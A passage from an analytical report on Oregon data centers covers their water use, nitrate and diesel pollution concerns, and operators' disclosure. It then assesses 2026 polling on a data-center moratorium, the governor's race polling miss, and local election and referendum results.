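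A Hermiston city official argued that data centers could help. They contributed to a system that stores river water underground in winter for use in summer, with room for 360 million gallons a year. This could leave more water in the river when fish need it most, unless new demand uses up the extra water.

Power plants can use far more water than the data centers they supply. Cochran and colleagues estimate that generating electricity for the Prineville campus used 19 billion gallons of water in 2024, about 270 times what the campus used for cooling. But using the regional average in their draft, 2.51 gallons per kilowatt-hour, the total would be only 4.3 billion gallons. Some of the water counted is evaporation from the reservoirs behind dams, and most of that evaporation would occur without data centers.

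### Google and The Dalles

The best evidence for the fear about secrecy comes from The Dalles. The city treated Google's water use as a trade secret and resisted a district attorney's request to release the figures, then settled the case and began publishing them. Former public works director Dave Anderson told the advisory committee that public trust had been the biggest challenge.

The evidence that Google has harmed the city's other water customers is weaker. City officials said the company pays the same rates as everyone else. It paid for half of a new pipeline and, under later terms, for new wells, reservoirs and pumps. They also said its payments kept a 2025 rate increase to 7% instead of 35%.

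These figures come from the city and cover prices, not the condition of the groundwater. The state lists The Dalles as a critical groundwater area, so the amount of water Google uses matters even if it pays its full share. Google said it chooses each site's cooling method after studying the local water supply, and that it has spent about $28 million on underground storage and related works.

### Nitrate in Morrow and Umatilla counties

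Nitrate gets into groundwater from fertilizer, manure and some industrial wastewater. Too much in drinking water can keep infants' blood from carrying enough oxygen. The federal limit is 10 milligrams per liter. Oregon put part of Morrow and Umatilla counties under special groundwater management because of nitrate in 1990, about two decades before Amazon built data centers there. Data centers didn't start the problem, so the dispute is about whether they have made it worse.

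Data centers could worsen nitrate pollution without adding any nitrate. Suppose a data center takes in 1,000 gallons of water containing 5 milligrams of nitrate per liter, and 800 gallons evaporate. The nitrate stays in the remaining 200 gallons, raising the concentration to 25 milligrams per liter, well over the drinking water limit. If this wastewater soaks into the ground, it can make the groundwater worse, unless a treatment plant removes the nitrate first.

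Kelly Campbell of the environmental group Columbia Riverkeeper told the advisory committee that data centers' water use is already worsening nitrate contamination in the two counties (Campbell, 2026, slide). Chemistry supports the mechanism, but measuring its effect would take data on how much wastewater each site releases, how much nitrate that water contains and where it goes.

Cochran and colleagues cite a March 2026 news report that Amazon would pay $20.5 million to settle a case over nitrate pollution in the region. The accusation was serious enough for Amazon to settle, but the settlement doesn't establish how much of the nitrate, if any, came from data centers.

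Amazon told the committee it needs water for cooling in Oregon during only about 7% of the year. It also said it had spent more than $250 million on water infrastructure in eastern Oregon and was helping develop treatment works for Umatilla and the Port of Morrow. Needing little water limits the possible harm but doesn't show where past wastewater went.

At least one claim went beyond the evidence. Verde, a Portland environmental justice group, told the committee in a presentation that people in eastern Oregon had died from nitrate contamination. When a committee member asked for evidence, the presenter, Rose Poton, said she had read the claim elsewhere and was not presenting it as confirmed. According to another answer, the Oregon Health Authority had not identified nitrate as the direct cause of those deaths.

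### Diesel generators

Data centers' backup diesel generators emit fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The generators normally run only during outages and tests, so the harm depends on how many hours they run, how clean their engines are and how many people live nearby. Having many generators at a site is a reason to ask for those figures, but it is weak evidence of pollution by itself.

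The POWER Act order doesn't directly regulate backup generators. The governor's advisers want operators to switch to renewable diesel by 2028, before the 2029 phase-out they also recommended, according to Baumhardt. Renewable diesel, made from fats and plant oils, would reduce the effect on the climate but would still produce exhaust. The Legislature has yet to act on either proposal, and the governor's freeze on pollution permits affects new generators, not existing ones.

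### What operators have not disclosed

Oregon has no statewide source of data on each data center's water use. Cochran and colleagues found that public information about it depends largely on each company's policy. Cities report water use to the state by type of customer and don't have to name the largest users. Most data centers send their wastewater to a city treatment plant, which reports only the combined discharge from all its customers.

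Even regulators have trouble learning how data centers use water. Mike Kucinski of the Oregon Department of Environmental Quality told the advisory committee that some data centers were reluctant to say where their water came from, how often they reused it and what chemicals they added. The department can't finish reviewing a permit without this information, so withholding it delays the companies' own projects. Kucinski knew of no general requirement to test the water that data centers discharge.

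The companies have begun to disclose more. Google publishes its water use every year, and in October Amazon said it would stop asking public officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Roger Wehner, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, told KLCC that the company had used them to keep costs down and never "to hide anything." Ending the agreements will let officials speak more freely, but it doesn't require Amazon to publish wastewater measurements.

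The advisory committee agreed by September that the state needed a central record of data centers' water and energy use. Such a record would quickly settle some arguments about how much they use. Harm to fish and groundwater would take longer to establish, because many of the data centers are new and farms, factories and cities also affect the water.

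## Comparing the poll with a later survey and the November 2026 election

About seven weeks after the July poll, DHM asked Oregon voters about data centers again, this time for Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB). KLCC reported in October that nearly two thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban on data centers and more than 70% opposed a new one near their home. Support for stopping construction had hardly changed since July.

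In the same survey, DHM also asked about the governor's race. It found the Republican, Christine Drazan, ahead by one point, but Governor Kotek won the November 3 election by about eight.

### The September survey

| | July poll | September survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | DHM | OPB |
| Interviews | July 23–28 | September 17–27 |
| Respondents | 600 registered voters | 915 likely voters |
| Method | Phone calls, and texts linking to an online form | The same |
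| Published margin of error | ±4 | ±3.24 |
| Policy | "A temporary halt on new AI data center construction" | A temporary ban on data centers, in OPB's description |
| In favor | 66% | Nearly two thirds |
| A data center near home | No published question | More than 70% opposed |
| Tax breaks | 73% opposed | No result reported |

The sample size and dates come from KLCC's *New poll shows Oregon governor’s race virtually deadlocked*. In its October story, OPB rounded both data center results and described the questions instead of quoting them. Readers therefore can't tell whether DHM limited the ban to AI data centers, how many people opposed it, or what respondents had heard earlier in the interview.

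For a change between two separate polls, the margin of error combines the margins of both. It is 3.8 points for the July result and about 3.1 for a result near 65% among 915 people:

√(3.8² + 3.1²) = 4.9 points

The two polls rule out a collapse, but support could have risen or fallen by almost 5 points without the polls showing it.

The second survey makes it much less likely that July's 66% was a sampling fluke. It also shows that the result holds among likely voters, who matter more to politicians than registered voters do. It came after a month of heavy news coverage in which both candidates for governor endorsed a moratorium.

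Agreement between two polls by the same firm is weaker evidence against errors that both could share. DHM reached people the same way each time, and people who ignored its texts in July probably ignored them in September too. The word "temporary" could also have led people in both surveys to imagine a pause of a few months. A poll by a different firm using a different method would have been a better check.

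Even DHM's own polls don't always agree this closely. In a poll the firm ran for The Oregonian from September 24 to October 1, 21% of the 600 registered voters surveyed thought the state was headed in the right direction, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Oregon voters have alarming view of the state, poll reveals* (2026). The figure was 29% in the OPB survey, which overlapped with that poll by four days. This 8-point difference exceeds its margin of error, which is a little over 4 points.

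The difference between registered and likely voters can't explain the gap. Apparently 549 people in The Oregonian's poll were likely voters, and even if they included everyone who gave the optimistic answer, only 23% of them would have given it. The share who said "wrong direction" was almost the same in both polls (59% and 58%), so the polls may have differed in how they handled people who weren't sure. Small differences like that can move a result by several points, so the near-exact match on the halt is probably partly luck.

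The Oregonian's poll can't be used as a third measure of opinion on data centers. KLCC's *2 new polls suggest Kotek may lead in Oregon governor’s race* (2026) covers only the governor's race, and the newspaper had not posted detailed results when that article appeared.

The September survey, as reported by OPB, confirms July's finding on the halt but not those on tax breaks or data centers. After listing July's figures on all three, Brannan wrote in Street Roots that the findings "held steady" in the fall. But OPB reported nothing new on tax breaks, and its figure of more than 70% measured opposition to a data center near home, while July's 71% measured negative impressions.

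Polls elsewhere make both September results plausible. In Vermont, 64% supported a statewide ban on large data centers and 20% opposed it, according to NHPR's *Roughly two-thirds of Vermonters support a statewide ban on large data centers*. Support was 78% among Democrats and 48% among Republicans. Gallup found in May that 71% of Americans opposed a data center near where they live, as News From The States reported.

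### How far DHM missed in the governor's race

DHM first asked the 915 voters whom they would choose, and 46% said Drazan, 44% said Kotek and 8% were undecided. After DHM asked the undecided voters which way they leaned, Drazan had 47%, Kotek had 46% and Brett Smith of the Pacific Green Party had 3%, with 5% still undecided. John Horvick of DHM said the results that included these leanings gave the clearest picture of the race.

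Three days after the election, with most votes counted, Kotek led by more than 8 points, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Drazan conceded that afternoon. Counting Kotek's final lead as 8 points and DHM's figure as −1, the miss was about 9 points. The margin of error on the lead, from the same formula as for the Republican lead on the halt, was:

1.96 × √((0.47 + 0.46 − (0.47 − 0.46)²) / 915) = 0.062, or about 6 points

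So the miss was 1.5 times the margin of error. If nobody had changed their mind and the sample had been perfectly random, chance would produce an error that big in about one in 200 polls. Weighting would make such an error more likely, but even with a design effect of 1.5, the margin would be nearly 8 points, still smaller than the miss.

Other polls of the race missed in the same direction:

| Pollster and client | Interviews | Respondents | Lead | Miss | Margin on the lead |
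|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Opinion Strategies, for Drazan's campaign | June 22–24 | 600 registered voters | Drazan by 4 | 12 | 8 |
| DHM, for OPB | September 17–27 | 915 likely voters | Drazan by 1 | 9 | 6 |
| DHM, for The Oregonian | September 24 – October 1 | 549 likely voters | Kotek by 2 | 6 | 8 |
| GBAO, for Kotek's campaign | October 1–4 | 800 likely voters | Kotek by 4 | 4 | 6 |

The June figures come from Oregon Catalyst's *7 reasons why Drazan leads Kotek by 4%* (2026). The margins of error in the last column ignore weighting. Campaigns choose which of their polls to release, so the two campaign polls deserve less trust than the others. DHM's poll for The Oregonian did better, and chance could explain its miss. But DHM's two polls combined show a tie among 1,464 voters, with a margin of error of about 5 points on the lead. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain an 8-point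 miss.

Some voters probably decided late. DHM finished its interviews for OPB 37 days before the election. If every undecided voter had then chosen Kotek, she would have won by 51% to 47%. If 2 in every 100 voters had also switched from Drazan to Kotek, she would have won by 53% to 45%. The early count fits this explanation fairly well, with Kotek at 51.8% and Drazan at 45.5% after more than 1.5 million ballots, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek projected to win re-election*. DHM had Drazan's share nearly right, and its error was mostly in Kotek's.

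There were signs of this beforehand. More than 20% of Kotek's supporters in the OPB survey had an unfavorable opinion of her, and Horvick said some voters who would normally support her did not yet do so. In KLCC's *Poll position* (2026), the OPB reporter Dirk VanderHart warned that the same thing had happened in 2022, when Drazan led most polls in October and then lost to Kotek by about 3.5 points.

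DHM may also have misjudged who would vote. Democrats did very well across the country in November, and a likely-voter sample based on ordinary turnout would have included too few of them. It's also possible that the people who answered DHM's calls and texts were unhappier with the governor than the people who didn't. The published figures don't show which of these explanations is right, and more than one may be.

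Voters' decisions to back Kotek in late October wouldn't make their July answers about data centers wrong, and the July poll didn't have to predict turnout because it surveyed registered voters. Having too few respondents of the kind who voted for Kotek could affect the July poll too, but it would probably have made DHM's figure for the halt too low, since Democrats supported the halt more. Replacing 4.5 Republicans in every 100 respondents with Democrats, enough to move a lead by 9 points, would raise support for the halt from 66% to about 67%.

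If DHM had instead overstated the halt's lead by 9 points, the actual lead would be 32 points rather than 41, with about 61.5% in favor and 29.5% against. An error twice as large would still leave a lead of 23 points. For tax breaks, a 9-point error would cut the opponents' lead from 52 points to 43.

However, the election can't test the wording of the halt question. The poll's question about voting for Kotek offers the same choice as the ballot, and voters know what that choice means. Nobody has specified the length or terms of the halt, so a pollster could predict the election accurately and still get a misleading answer about the halt.

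### How both candidates came to back a moratorium

Neither candidate opposed data centers at the start of the campaign. VanderHart told KLCC that Kotek had put off any big step in 2025 because she wanted more evidence, and that the platform Drazan released in 2026 did not mention data centers at first.

Kotek's campaign attacked first, in a press release on August 7, three days after DHM published its July results. It criticized Drazan for voting against the POWER Act, the 2025 law on what data centers pay for electricity. Drazan replied by blaming Kotek for more than a decade of "tax giveaways," referring partly to a 2012 vote on how Oregon taxes technology companies. According to OPB, Drazan still opposed what she called an "arbitrary moratorium" at the end of August, though she supported communities that turned data centers away.

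The television ads started in early September, with Drazan accusing Kotek of having "rolled out the red carpet" for data centers. A few days later, Kotek said in her own advertising that Drazan had "put data centers ahead of Oregonians." Dake and VanderHart (2026) reported in *OPB Politics Now* that both candidates announced their support for a moratorium within hours of each other in the week of September 8. Kotek followed up in October with her freeze on pollution permits.

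Drazan's change is more striking because it put her at odds with President Donald Trump, a fellow Republican, who had written in August that communities that rejected data centers would become "backwards and poor." Horvick told the Oregon Capital Chronicle, in a story OPB republished, that tying an opponent to data centers was "basic blocking and tackling," meaning that any competent campaign would do it.

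The timing suggests that the candidates were following public opinion, since the July poll found a large majority for a halt before either of them endorsed a statewide one. But the timing doesn't prove that DHM's poll persuaded anyone, because campaigns do their own polling and both candidates had received a warning in the May primaries.

By the time DHM polled for OPB, voters had heard both candidates endorse a moratorium. That could have raised support, especially among Republicans, since in July many of them had called it a Democratic position. OPB's data center figures aren't broken down by party, so they don't show whether Republican support changed.

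The industry had begun to respond with its own advertising. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, founded the group Oregon Connects in March. By mid-October it was running television and web ads on the energy and economic benefits of data centers. Amazon also pledged $1 billion that month to U.S. communities where it has data centers.

Amazon's political donations in Oregon were small by comparison. KLCC counted $65,000 to legislators, statewide officials and political groups since September 2024, including $2,000 to Drazan. Amazon had also given $40,000 over three years to a committee controlled by three large farms in eastern Oregon, and was its biggest donor. None of this had visibly changed opinion by late September, but much of the spending may have come too late to show up in the survey. OPB has not published a later survey.

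Because Kotek and Drazan both ended up supporting a halt, the governor's race can't show how many Oregonians want one. Voters who opposed a halt had no major candidate to choose, and Kotek could have won by 8 points whether support for it was 66% or 36%. On data centers, the two still differed over their records and over tax breaks, which Drazan said she would keep. But they also differed over Trump, schools, housing and taxes, so nobody can tell from the total which votes were about data centers.

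### The Washington County elections

Voters in Washington County had a clearer choice. Two critics of data centers, Myrna Muñoz and Tammy Carpenter, had won Democratic primaries there in May, and Muñoz had made the issue a key part of her campaign. In November, candidates who promised to rein in data centers won across the county, and Brannan interviewed five of the winners. Their main goal at the state level is a three-year moratorium, which is much stricter than the halt in DHM's question.

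Sam Diaz, who runs the land-use group 1000 Friends of Oregon and helps lead the coalition against data centers, said the victories showed that the state was "hungry for a new direction." The results support only the narrower conclusion that taking a hard line on data centers did not stop these candidates from winning and probably helped Muñoz.

The May contests were primaries among Democrats, the group most in favor of a halt. Even among Democrats, only 53% of registered voters took part statewide. The November candidates ran in a very good year for Democrats, and many would have won anyway. They also campaigned on the cost of living, so their votes were not necessarily about data centers. Interviews with winners also leave out any critics of the industry who lost.

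Washington County, which has a large cluster of data centers, isn't typical of Oregon either. In July, support for the halt was the same in the three Portland-area counties combined as in the whole state. If data centers decided more votes in Washington County than elsewhere, it was most likely because people there cared more about the issue, since there's no sign that opinion there was more one-sided.

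A referendum is more like DHM's question than a race between candidates is, because voters answer yes or no to one policy. The polling firm Redbud Consulting tracked 47 local referendums on data centers in November, most of them in Ohio, Maine, Illinois and Kansas. Voters approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 where counting was complete, according to Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026). Those towns aren't a random sample, since referendums usually happen where opponents have already organized. Still, with results this lopsided, it is hard to argue that people oppose data centers only in polls.

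### How much voters cared

Voters can support a halt without caring much about it. In July, 49% of voters strongly supported the halt, but DHM's published questions did not include one on how data centers compared with other problems. DHM asked about this in September in two ways, which gave very different impressions.

When DHM asked for the top problem facing the state, data centers and AI "barely rated," in KLCC's words. The cost of living, housing affordability, high taxes and the job market made up 52% of answers, and homelessness and poor leadership were also common. But when DHM asked about particular issues, 72% said data centers would influence their vote, well below the shares for the cost of living, the economy and schools.

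The 72% is easy to misread because people can say that any number of issues will influence their vote, and few like to admit that a subject in the news makes no difference. The figure also includes voters who favor data centers. Asking for the single biggest problem is a better guide to priorities because it forces people to choose. But it leaves out anything they rank second or third, so almost no one may name an issue that matters to most voters.

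National surveys that asked voters how much the issue matters suggest that it matters a great deal to about a quarter of them. In May, Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 71% of registered voters considered a candidate's views on data centers at least somewhat important, close to OPB's 72%, but only 26% called them very important. In the AP Voter Poll in November, about three quarters of voters opposed a new data center in their community, but about one quarter said AI data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress. Government corruption and the cost of living ranked well above data centers.

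If Oregon resembles the country, most people there who support a halt would not change their vote over it. That helps explain why the candidates moved so easily to endorse a moratorium. Many voters supported one and few were likely to punish a candidate for endorsing it, so doing so carried little political risk. Although few voters ranked data centers as their top issue, campaigns and other groups across the country spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned them, according to the Associated Press.

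The low ranking may understate concern about data centers, because some people who name the cost of living as Oregon's biggest problem may be thinking partly of their electric bills and blaming data centers for them. Several of the Washington County winners described affordability and data centers as a single problem, and Democrats elsewhere campaigned the same way. A pollster could find out how common that view is by asking people who name the cost of living what they think is causing it.
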